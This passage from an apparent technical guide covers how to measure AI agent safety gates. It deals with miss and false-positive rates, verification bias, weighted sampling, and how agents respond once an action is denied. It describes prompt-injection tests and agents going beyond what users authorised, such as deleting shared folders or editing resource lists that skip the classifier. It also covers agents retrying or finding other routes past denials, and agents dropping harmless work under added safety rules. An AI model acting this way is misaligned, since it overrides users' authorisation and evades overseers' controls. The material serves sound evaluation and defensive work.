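A breakdown can also show which part of a gate causes wrong blocks. In its strictest configuration, the gate in *Parallax* blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A single classifier caused 14 of these blocks, all on four types of action: writing files, deleting files, sending email and making web requests. Its developers had trained it to detect malicious instructions in text, and it misclassified ordinary actions as malicious with complete confidence. The default configuration sends those types of action to a language model instead, which removed the 14 errors. The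 language model caused the other four blocks, on commands that both configurations handle the same way. *Parallax* attributes these four to variation between runs, so the default configuration's perfect score was probably partly luck.

When several rules can match one action, the team should break the rate down by counting both the false positives each rule caused alone and the total it contributed to. If two rules flag the same harmless upload, removing only one of them would still leave the upload flagged.

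Each team also needs its own false-positive rate, because a company-wide average over actions gives the most weight to the teams that run the most agents. A finance group with 1% of the company's actions could have a 20% false-positive rate and add only 0.2 percentage points to the company-wide rate.

Small groups give wide intervals, but they can still reveal a workflow that the gate always blocks. If the gate wrongly flags three out of three acceptable actions of one type, in three separate sessions, the Wilson interval for that type starts at 44%. Showing that the gate rarely blocks a workflow's acceptable actions takes far more data. After ten acceptable actions with no false positives, the rate could still be as high as 28%. A team that checks dozens of groups will find some that look bad by chance, so it should respond to a high rate in a small group by reading those cases. Before the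 run, it can add limits for its most important workflows to the pass criteria, alongside the limit for the average.

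## Estimating how many dangerous actions the gate misses

Reviewers can find false positives by checking the flagged actions. Misses are harder to find because they are among the actions the gate allowed, which may outnumber the flagged ones two hundred to one, and nothing in the log distinguishes them. The examples below count only dangerous actions, meaning unacceptable actions that could do serious harm, but the same arithmetic applies to any unacceptable action.

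### What goes wrong when reviewers check mostly flags

A team that labels only flagged actions will find no misses, so it will estimate a false-negative rate of zero however bad the gate is. Labelling a few allowed actions as well doesn't fix this if the team just adds up the labels. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, a term from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. In medicine, it arises when patients who test positive on a cheap test are more likely than others to get the expensive test that settles the diagnosis.

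*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. The test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. If doctors verify everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative, they will find the 80 caught cases and 2 of the 20 missed ones. The test then seems to have caught 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, but it caught 80%. The precision estimate is still correct, at 47%, because it depends only on patients who tested positive.

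Begg and Greenes corrected the error by scaling each group's results up to the size of the whole group. For a gate, the correction is

missed = allowed actions × share of the labelled allowed actions that were dangerous

false-negative rate = missed / (missed + caught).

In Alonzo's example, 830 patients tested negative. Of the 83 whose disease status was verified, 2 had the disease, so the estimate is 830 × 2/83 = 20 missed cases, which is correct.

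The correction can change a result greatly. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, who had a heart scan to look for narrowed arteries. Doctors checked 50 of the 80 abnormal scans with an invasive test, but only 28 of the 407 normal ones. Among the patients they checked, the scan had caught 74% of those with disease, but the corrected figure is 24%.

That 24% is right only if the 28 patients were typical of everyone with a normal scan. They probably weren't, since doctors tend to order an invasive test for patients who worry them. If so, the scan caught more than 24%. Depending on how many of the 409 unchecked patients were ill, it could have caught anything from 10% to 83%. Labels from users' complaints have the same weakness, because people complain about the damage they notice. A team should pick allowed actions at random for reviewers to check.

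### An estimate from a random sample

Suppose a shadow run contains 100,000 actions. The gate flagged 500, and reviewers labelled all of them and found 300 dangerous ones. The reviewers also labelled a random 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged actions and found 2 dangerous ones. The estimated number of misses is 99,500 × 2/2,000, or about 100, and the false-negative rate is about 100/400, or 25%. Adding up the labels without scaling up the sample would give 2 misses out of 302 dangerous actions, or 0.7%.

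The 25% is very uncertain because it depends on two finds. An exact binomial interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%. That means between 12 and 359 misses among the allowed actions, and a false-negative rate between 4% and 54%. (The Wilson formula gives 8% to 55%.) One find more or less makes a large difference:

| Dangerous actions found in the 2,000 | Estimated misses | False-negative rate | 95% limits |
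|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | up to 33% |
| 1 | 50 | 14% | 0.4% to 48% |
| 2 | 100 | 25% | 4% to 54% |
| 3 | 149 | 33% | 9% to 59% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 2008). They simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUROC of 0.75, then verified about 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores. In five repetitions on the same patients, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They also cite a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. That study had found no false negatives, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

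Since each find in the example stands for about 50 misses, a second reviewer should check every find. Dobi and colleagues do a similar check at Pinterest when the measured rate of violations jumps. They label the same items again and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. The reviewers should also check whether the two finds came from the same session. If they did, the true interval would be even wider.

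The limit in the top row comes from the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* actions contains no dangerous ones, the upper 95% limit for their share is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

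If reviewers label 2,000 allowed actions and find none dangerous, the upper limit on the share of allowed actions that are dangerous is 0.15%. Across all 99,500 allowed actions, that is as many as 149 misses, so the gate could still be missing a third of the dangerous actions. To show that it misses less than 10%, reviewers would have to label about 9,000 allowed actions and find none dangerous. At two minutes each, that would take 300 hours.

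### Sampling riskier actions more heavily

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they look more often where misses are likely. The team gives every allowed action a risk score and samples high-scoring actions more heavily. It then corrects for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each dangerous action found as 1/*π* actions, where *π* is the chance that the action had of entering the sample. For example, a dangerous action with a one-in-four chance counts as four.

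For example, suppose a model scores the 99,500 allowed actions, and the team still has time to label 2,000.

| | Highest 2,000 scores | Other 97,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions labelled | 500 | 1,500 |
| Weight of each | 4 | 65 |
| Dangerous actions found | 23 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 92 | 0 |

The estimated false-negative rate is 92/392, or 23%. The usual interval for a weighted sample is 17% to 29%, compared with 4% to 54% for the simple random sample.

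However, the upper end of that interval is too low. The formula treats the 97,500 low-scoring actions as free of misses because reviewers found none there. By the rule of three, those actions could still contain up to 195 misses. Adding these to the 92 would make the false-negative rate 49%. So the weighted sample gives good evidence that the gate misses at least a sixth of dangerous actions, but much weaker evidence that it misses less than a third. To lower the limit of 195 to 50, reviewers would need to label nearly 6,000 low-scoring actions and find no misses. A team could collect those labels over several months if the gate and the agent stay the same.

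How much the method helps depends on the score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested it on six datasets where the models' true errors were known. Their version divides the cases into groups and samples by score within each group. On a model that reads handwritten digits and is wrong 1% of the time, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, so 100 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 900 randomly chosen ones would. On loan defaults, it was only 1.4 times as efficient. Sampling by score without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling on one breast cancer dataset.

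A gate's own confidence is a poor risk score by itself, because an action that the gate confidently misjudged gets a low score and reviewers will rarely see it. A score from a different model, or a simple list of risky commands, is less likely to miss the same dangerous actions. Whichever score the team uses, every action needs some chance of selection, so Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to each item's score and give items with no score a typical one. With these precautions, a score that gets worse over time widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. The team must also store each action's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it may not be able to reconstruct that chance later.

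If a gate has two stages, reviewers can look for missed dangerous actions among the calls that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. In Anthropic's test of auto mode on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the full classifier missed 57, but its first stage missed only 18, so the second stage must have cleared the other 39. On the company's real traffic, about 8% of calls were flagged and then cleared. If misses there followed the same pattern, reviewers would find two-thirds of them in that 8%, but would still have to sample the rest of the traffic for the remaining third.

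### Published miss rates from prepared cases

Because live misses are rare, developers also test gates on cases they know to be dangerous. Some come from past incidents, some are synthetic, and some are "seeded", meaning developers plant a dangerous proposal in an otherwise ordinary session. Developers then know how many dangerous actions the gate should catch, and they can create as many cases as they need.

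| Gate | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | The same test with all kinds of attack | 9.8% |

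An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is the most relevant figure for a team whose agents face no attackers, but it comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains only actions that a person noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the classifier's first stage, so the miss rate on new overeager actions may be higher.

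In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. A team that writes synthetic cases should include requests like this, which come close to authorising the dangerous action but don't, because a test containing only obviously unauthorised commands would not reveal the weakness.

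The synthetic set of 1,000 gives a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but it reflects only chance variation among similar invented cases. In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Anthropic found that the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, so adding a routine approval prompt behind the gate would have caught about one miss in twenty.

Auto-review's results depend on which attacks are counted. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 99.3% of injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads) that aimed to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed, so some of the cases counted as misses may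 have disputed labels. Auto-review also caught 96.1% of the cases in a hard version of the MonitoringBench test, but there it only had to reject one action anywhere in a session, which is easier than catching each dangerous action.

### Why the rates cannot be combined or carried over

A single miss rate for each gate can mislead because it depends on how many real and synthetic cases were tested. Auto mode missed about 9 of the 52 real actions and 57 of the 1,000 synthetic ones, or 6.3% of the total. The combined rate is this low mostly because Anthropic generated 1,000 synthetic cases. If it had generated 100 and the gate had performed equally well on them, the combined rate would have been about 10%.

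The gate's miss rate in live work depends on the mix of dangerous actions there. If 80% of a team's dangerous actions were overeager and 20% were attempts to send data out, the two published rates would imply a live miss rate of 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 5.7%, or about 15%. But the team has to estimate that split from labelled live actions, and it may have found only a handful of dangerous ones.

Even with the right mix, each set of prepared cases would have to be as difficult as the live actions it stands for. Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit sick and healthy people separately to evaluate a test. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, such studies tend to pick people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. This spectrum bias makes a test look better than it is. Synthetic actions can do the same for the gate if they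 are obvious thefts and deletions. Attacks by professional testers make the gate look worse than it is, because the testers keep the ones that succeed.

The two products' rates can't be compared with each other either, because each company wrote its own cases. Trębacz and colleagues also don't say how many cases their percentages are based on, so nobody else can calculate an uncertainty interval for them.

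Prepared cases are more useful for comparing two versions of one gate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested both versions on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

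Holding back the second set matters because a developer can fix the exact attacks it has seen without improving the gate on any others. Reporting losses as well as gains is also good practice, since a change in the average would hide the losses. Across the shared and held-back attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic. It also doesn't report how the change affected false positives, and a gate that had only become stricter would also have missed fewer attacks. A team that repeats this test should also run both versions on a set of acceptable actions.

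### Repeated attempts and well-behaved agents

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could make an agent do something harmful. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 4.2%. The actual limit is somewhere between the two. For example, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 720 runs give as much information as about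 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. That correlation can't be estimated from results with no successes, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether gates respect authorisation, likewise notes that its 160 test inputs are 40 scenarios, each with four versions of what the user had authorised, rather than 160 independent scenarios.

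The result is also weak evidence about the gate itself. With auto mode off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so a gate that approved everything would have had about an even chance of the same perfect score with one such model. The test shows that the agent and gate together resisted these attacks, but nearly all of that resistance came from the agent.

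OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to attack, so its results are more informative about its gate. The attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137) with full access and 5.83% (42) with Auto-review. Auto-review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the figures.

Better agents make the miss rate harder to estimate because they take fewer dangerous actions. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the authorization scope stated, the agents stayed within it, so the reruns included no unauthorized actions from which to calculate the gates' miss rate.

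Replaying or planting actions avoids having to wait for the agent to misbehave, but some products make it difficult. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, could test auto mode only inside Claude Code. The researchers put each test action in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) so that the agent would propose it, and they could not score the actions it never proposed. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because the user now seemed to have asked for it. A team that controls its own gate can send a planted action straight to it, along with a real session's history, but should check that the history doesn't accidentally authorise the action.

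### Actions the gate never sees

A dangerous action can also get through because the gate never judged it. If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that bypass the gate and *b* is the gate's false-negative rate on the rest, the overall share that gets through is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*b*.

The best measurement of both parts comes from AmPermBench, the set of 128 ambiguous operations tasks that Yang and colleagues later reused. In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran the tasks with auto mode and an earlier agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied how precisely the request was worded, how many objects it might cover, and whether it concerned a test or a production system. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A stronger model labelled these actions by comparing them with the reference answers, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

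| | Out-of-scope actions | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| Never sent to the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

The researchers resampled whole tasks to calculate a 95% interval of 74% to 87% for the 81%. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it judged, or 32%. The gate made little difference to the share of tasks that ended both safely and successfully, which was 29.7% without auto mode and 32.8% with it.

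The 51 actions that bypassed the classifier were all file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review because users can inspect and undo them through version control. In the test, the project folder also held files listing the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues saw no sign that the agent was trying to evade the gate.

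How much this gap matters elsewhere depends on where a team keeps its important data. Deleting a line from a local file does not normally delete anything from a cloud storage service, so the 51 edits partly reflect how the researchers built their simulation. But some teams keep their server settings and access rules in project files, and other software applies any changes automatically, so an edit can do as much damage as a command. *Shall We Approve?*, published in October 2026, tested a later version of Claude Code, in which file operations allowed inside the working folder still skipped the classifier.

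Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden objects side by side. Their 81% is even less comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers only the classifier. Their 70% is more comparable with the 54% (13 of 24) that Yang and colleagues found with a newer agent and classifier, since both figures count only actions that the classifier judged. The interval for the 54% runs from 35% to 72%, so the newer gate may or may not be better.

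The classifier was somewhat better at catching broad actions than narrow ones. Together, the classifier and the file exemption let through 94% of out-of-scope actions in tasks that named a single target and 78% in the most broadly worded tasks, though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier flags large batches without checking whether each target is authorised. If so, a seeded test of only mass deletions would underestimate the gate's miss rate, and the team should also plant deletions of a single wrong branch or job.

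The actions that Auto-review doesn't check are the ones inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm there without triggering a review. The reviewer's 90.3% catch rate does not apply to these actions.

A random sample of allowed actions should therefore include those that bypassed the gate, as a separate group with its own estimate. Because verdicts don't block anything in shadow mode, the team can also send a sample of these bypassing actions to the gate and log the verdicts separately. If the gate flags the dangerous edits, the team can send such edits to it under enforcement so that it blocks them. If it allows them, the team will need another control, such as making the important files read-only for the agent.

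## How agents behave once their actions are blocked

A shadow log predicts what would happen in a session under enforcement only up to and including the first action the gate would have blocked. The agent takes every later action without ever having been blocked, and the error rates in the previous two sections include those later actions.

### Where the log stops predicting

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a failing nightly build working again. The session might go like this:

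| Step | Shadow mode | Enforcement (one possible course) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the build log and finds that the disk is full | The same |
| 2 | It deletes a cache folder that other teams share (would-be block) | It proposes the same deletion and receives a denial |
| 3 | It reruns the build, and the disk fills up again | It deletes the build's own old output |
| 4 | It deletes two more shared folders (two would-be blocks) | It reruns the build, which passes |
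| 5 | It reruns the build, which passes | It reports that the build works |

In shadow mode, the gate logs three would-be blocks and the build works. Under enforcement, the gate denies one action and the build also works here, but the agent could just as easily have given up at step 3 and left the build broken. The shadow log shows only that the gate would have denied the first deletion, and even that assumes the agent behaves the same way in both modes until the first denial. This assumption may fail if the agent's instructions mention the gate only under enforcement.

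SELinux's log-only permissive mode has the same problem. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that the messages logged in permissive mode can differ from those in enforcing mode. If enforcing mode denies a program access to a directory, the program may stop there, and SELinux logs one denial. In permissive mode, the program goes on to read the files in the directory, and SELinux also logs a denial for each file.

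Permissive mode also distorts the count in the opposite direction, because it logs a repeated denial only once. In a test that the engineer Petr Lautrbach posted in reply to Trieger's *Typo in section 4.5* (2020), three identical attempts at a forbidden command left six denial records in enforcing mode but only one in permissive mode. An action gate can avoid this second distortion by logging every repeat, but it can't avoid the first, which arises because the program carries on. The first distortion is also harder to correct for with agents, because an agent responds to an error by making a new plan, while an ordinary program responds in a way its programmer fixed in advance.

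### What an agent can do after a denial

In the build example, the agent has five broad options after the denial:

- It can find a safe alternative, such as deleting the build's own old output.
- It can ask the user whether the shared folder may go.
- It can try the same deletion again.
- It can look for another route to the same effect, a risk that leads OpenAI to monitor for attempts to game its reviewer.
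- It can abandon work that is still possible, for example by also skipping a harmless configuration fix that the user had asked for.

The best response depends on whether the denial was right and whether a permitted way forward exists. If the user did want the shared folder deleted, asking them takes a minute and solves the problem. If no permitted action would free enough space, the agent should stop and explain why.

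A gate's designer can influence how an agent responds to a denial. Anthropic accompanies each denial with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns specific feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter, and lets the agent revise its call a limited number of times. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats denials as a normal part of operation and lets the operator choose what happens next. In one mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In the most permissive mode, a language model writes and grants new permissions while the agent retries, so a denial only delays the action. *AC4A* warns that an attacker could manipulate this model.

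### How often agents recover

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. After the seven denials in their illustrative snapshot, the agent took a safer path four times and stopped to ask the user three times. They don't report how many denials the overall figure covers or who judged the solutions acceptable. The figure also comes from a gate that reviews only requests to leave a sandbox, and the agent can often do something useful inside the sandbox instead.

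*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of denials. The researchers tested a rule-based gate, also called LeanGuard, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They used five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model did every task once without a gate, once with bare denials and once with explained denials. In a bare denial, the model is told only that the call did not run. An explained denial also includes the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

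| | No gate | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | 0 | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 0 | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | – | 30% | 22% |

Explaining denials made the agents less repetitive and helped them recover more often. The evidence that it also helped them finish tasks is weaker. Task completion dropped with both kinds of denial compared with no gate, and only the drop with bare denials was statistically significant. However, the two-point difference between bare and explained denials could be due to chance.

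LeanGuard's recovery rates are lower than Codex's "more than half", but they measure something narrower. LeanGuard counts a recovery only when the agent meets the missing requirement and the denied action then runs, so finding a different way to help the customer doesn't count. In about a fifth of the 1,613 denials that came from the policy, the right response was to drop the action, because the agent had already done it (191 cases) or the policy ruled it out entirely (153 cases).

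In other cases, a small edit would have made the blocked call acceptable. The researchers had Lean search for a permitted edit to each of the 252 calls that failed because of an argument's value. It found and proved one for 88 of them, usually a refund to the original payment method rather than a different one. The search ran after the sessions had ended, so no agent received these suggestions.

Part of the drop in success probably came from the gate's own errors. Success fell by about eight points in the retail tasks and hardly changed or rose slightly in the others. Two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the policy the agents were supposed to follow, and those two alone accounted for 164 of the stopped calls, most of them in retail. A team that sees completion fall under enforcement should check whether the denials were correct before blaming the agent's reaction to them.

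Other models also benefit from explanations, though not equally. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that blocks an action until a required safeguard is in place, such as a content scan before an upload. They made the service that provides the safeguard fail on its first three calls. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate gave generic feedback and 21 of 33 when it gave guidance on how to meet the requirement. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Two other models gained less, one because it already completed nearly every task without the guidance.

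### Lost work and extra cost

A safety rule can also make an agent drop harmless work. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 rules from records of past failures and added them to Claude Code's instructions. They ran Claude Code on 100 tasks, three times each. Each task combined one problem step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, with legitimate steps that the agent should still complete.

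The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing unrelated files or inventing results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. Reviewers found that in 55 of the 300 runs, however, the rules had kept the agent from doing some harmless work. In 29 of those 55, the rules had also prevented something bad, but after avoiding the problem step, the agent failed to finish other steps that it could have done safely. Overall, the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

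AgentGuard adds instructions but doesn't intercept actions, so these agents never received a denial. The 55 runs show how agents behave when cautioned. Blocked agents may give up more or less often. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, and this may have affected their judgements.

A gate that judges single actions fairly well may still change the outcomes of whole sessions very little. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested gates for agents that operate a desktop computer. Their best gate classified 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly. They also ran an agent on 45 tasks that it could complete either safely or by a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without a gate, the agent finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With the gate, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the gate ended the other two runs after rejecting three proposals in a row. One of those two had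 been a safe success without the gate, and the gate turned only one unsafe run into a safe one. The agent's reaction to denials was probably not the main reason for this small effect, because the gates did much worse on single actions from this kind of task than on the full set.

Safety scores can also improve because an agent gets less done. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested gates that use a model's predictions of an action's consequences. On digital workflows, enforcement raised the safety scores of all four agents by about 3 to 10 points out of 100 but lowered task completion for three of them. When the researchers replaced one agent's predictions with irrelevant content, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points but its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and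 completion fell to 13.7. A team that measures only harm after turning on a gate could mistake a result like that for success.

Enforcement also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as running without a gate. Some of the extra tokens came from the predictions, which a shadow run would also make. The rest came from agents revising their plans after a denial, so they would not appear in a shadow run.

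### What repeated attempts do to the miss rate

Auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions applies to a single proposal. If an agent makes *k* attempts at something forbidden, and each has an independent chance *b* of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ.

With *b* at 17%, this gives a 31% chance that at least one of two attempts gets through, and a 43% chance for three. A gate that stops five out of six dangerous proposals could therefore fail to stop more than 40% of agents that try three times.

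Most agents are less persistent than that. If *r* is the chance that the agent tries again after each denial, up to a limit of three attempts, the chance that one gets through is

*b*(1 + *r*(1 − *b*) + *r*²(1 − *b*)²).

This is the same 43% when *r* is 100%, and 22% when *r* is 30%. The 30% is LeanGuard's figure for repeats after a bare denial. It is only an illustration here, because those were different agents facing different rules.

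Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of an action passing can be higher or lower than the formulas give. A rule-based gate always gives the same verdict on an identical call in an identical situation, so repeating the call achieves nothing. If auto mode worked that way, and 17% of dangerous actions always passed while the rest never did, the chance would still be 17% after three identical attempts. If instead half of dangerous actions had a 2% chance of passing and the other half a 32% chance, the average would still be 17%, but the chance of passing within three attempts would be 37% instead of 43%. It would be lower because the actions blocked the first time are mostly those the gate detects well.

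Yang and colleagues replayed the same actions and found that model-based gates are less consistent, so an identical proposal can pass on a second try by chance.

Later attempts may also be more likely to pass the gate than the first, because the agent now knows why it was blocked and the conversation may contain new messages from the user. In the build example, the agent might ask whether it can clear some space, and the user might answer "yes, go ahead" without knowing that the folder is shared. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined involved this kind of mistake about consent.

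The gate may be right to allow a proposal that follows a denial, for example if the agent switches to deleting its own files. Reviewers therefore need to label each new proposal separately, taking into account any permission the user has given since the denial.

### What limits on denials do

If an agent only repeats the same forbidden action, auto mode's limit of three denials in a row gives it three tries. Assuming the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. With only the limit of twenty denials per session, the agent could try twenty times, and the chance would be 98%. The limit of three therefore greatly reduces the risk from a persistent agent, but the risk is still higher than for a single attempt.

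Limits also end loops caused by false positives. In the invented log with 30 wrongly flagged uploads in one session, an agent that kept trying to upload would stop after three denials under enforcement. The log would show fewer false positives, but the person who needed the reports would be worse off because the job would be unfinished.

When a session reaches the limit of three denials in a row, the likely cause is a workflow that the gate always blocks or an agent that keeps trying something forbidden. Independent false positives are an unlikely cause because, at auto mode's published rate of 0.4%, they would block any given three actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. It is worth having a person read every session that reaches the limit.

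When an agent reaches the limit, *GuardianAgentBench* proposes blocking the call permanently and sending a person the full history with all the gate's feedback. In the headless mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs without a user interface, auto mode ends the process because no user is there to answer a question. A false positive that would have led to one question in an interactive session can therefore end an overnight run.

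A team can't choose these limits from its shadow log, because the log doesn't show how agents react to being refused. An agent with three would-be blocks in a row might have changed course after the first if it had been refused, and an agent with only one might have tried five times.

### Measuring the change before full enforcement

A team has three main ways to estimate how its agents will respond, each with a different bias.

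The easiest method is to cut off each session in the existing log just after its first would-be block and analyse what remains. This gives a sound estimate of how many sessions would have at least one denial and how often that first denial would be wrong. In the log with the 30 uploads, it reduces the number of false positives from 40 to 11, one for each affected session, and the false-positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.1%.

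That lower rate doesn't predict the denial rate under enforcement either, because some agents would try again and receive more denials. The method also provides no information about how agents recover, and it discards the most data from sessions where the first denial comes early. It therefore under-represents the later stages of the work that the gate interferes with most.

Sankar and colleagues used this method on a second set of tests and checked its main assumption, that runs with and without the gate match up to the first call the gate would stop. They started both runs of each test from the same state and set the agents to choose the likeliest output at every step. The transcripts matched exactly up to that call in 82.8% of pairs, and the researchers counted only those pairs. Live sessions will vary more because agents normally choose their outputs partly at random.

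**Replay the session and insert a denial.** To see what comes next, the team can recreate the moment of the first would-be block in a sandbox:

1. Restore the files, data and transcript as they were just before the flagged action.
2. Send the agent the exact denial that the gate would have sent.
3. Let the agent continue with the gate enforcing, and repeat this several times, since its choices will vary.
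4. Record which of the five responses it chose, whether it finished the task, and how many more denials it received.

The sample should include both correct and mistaken flags, because a good response to one may be a bad response to the other. The team can also try several wordings of the denial from the same starting point, which is an easy way to find out whether explanations help its own agents.

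The main bias comes from the sandbox. It may lack a service the agent would have used as a safe alternative, or allow something the live system would refuse. No real user is present to answer the agent's questions, and a model playing the user may agree too readily. In LeanGuard's tests, a model simulated the customer's confirmations and got some wrong, for example by leaving the customer's payment limit out of an approval. The agent may also behave more carefully than it would in live use if the sandbox looks artificial.

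The most direct method is a controlled trial on live work, randomised by session. At the start of each session, the software randomly chooses enforcement or shadow mode and keeps that setting until the end. The team then compares completed tasks, time taken, questions to users and harm done under each mode. Randomising by action would mix the effects of the two modes, because one denial can change everything that follows in the session.

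Such a trial needs many sessions because agents' results vary even when the gate blocks nothing. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model in the LeanGuard tests, got different results with bare and explained denials on 73 tasks. On 51 of those tasks, it received no denials under either condition, so the difference was due to chance. A trial would need about 2,200 sessions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 72.7% to 68.9%. LeanGuard detected that drop with 1,390 per group, partly because it ran the same tasks in both groups, which a team can't do with live work.

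The team can reduce this noise by running the gate in both groups and comparing only the sessions that reach a first block, real or would-be. The comparison is fair because both groups are treated the same up to that point. Suppose one session in ten reaches a block, and a denial lowers the success rate in those sessions from 70% to 50%. If the other sessions also succeed 70% of the time, the overall rate falls by only two points, and the team would need about 8,400 sessions per group to detect the drop. If the team compares only sessions that reach a block, it needs about 90 of them per group, which means running roughly 900 sessions per group.

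People can still contaminate the trial if their agent stops in one session and they reword the next request or restart in the hope of landing in the other group. Both make the groups more alike and hide part of the gate's effect. Randomising by user avoids much of this but leaves fewer independent units, so the trial has to run longer. The gate doesn't protect the shadow group, so any action the team blocks from the first day should stay blocked in both groups.

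### Slower changes

Some effects of enforcement take weeks to appear, because users adapt to denials too. If a gate judges actions against the user's messages, as auto mode does, users may learn to name the branch or folder they mean. That would reduce both misses and false positives, as stating the scope did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Users may instead learn to begin every request with "you have my permission to do whatever you need", which would also reduce false positives but could make the gate miss more actions it should block.

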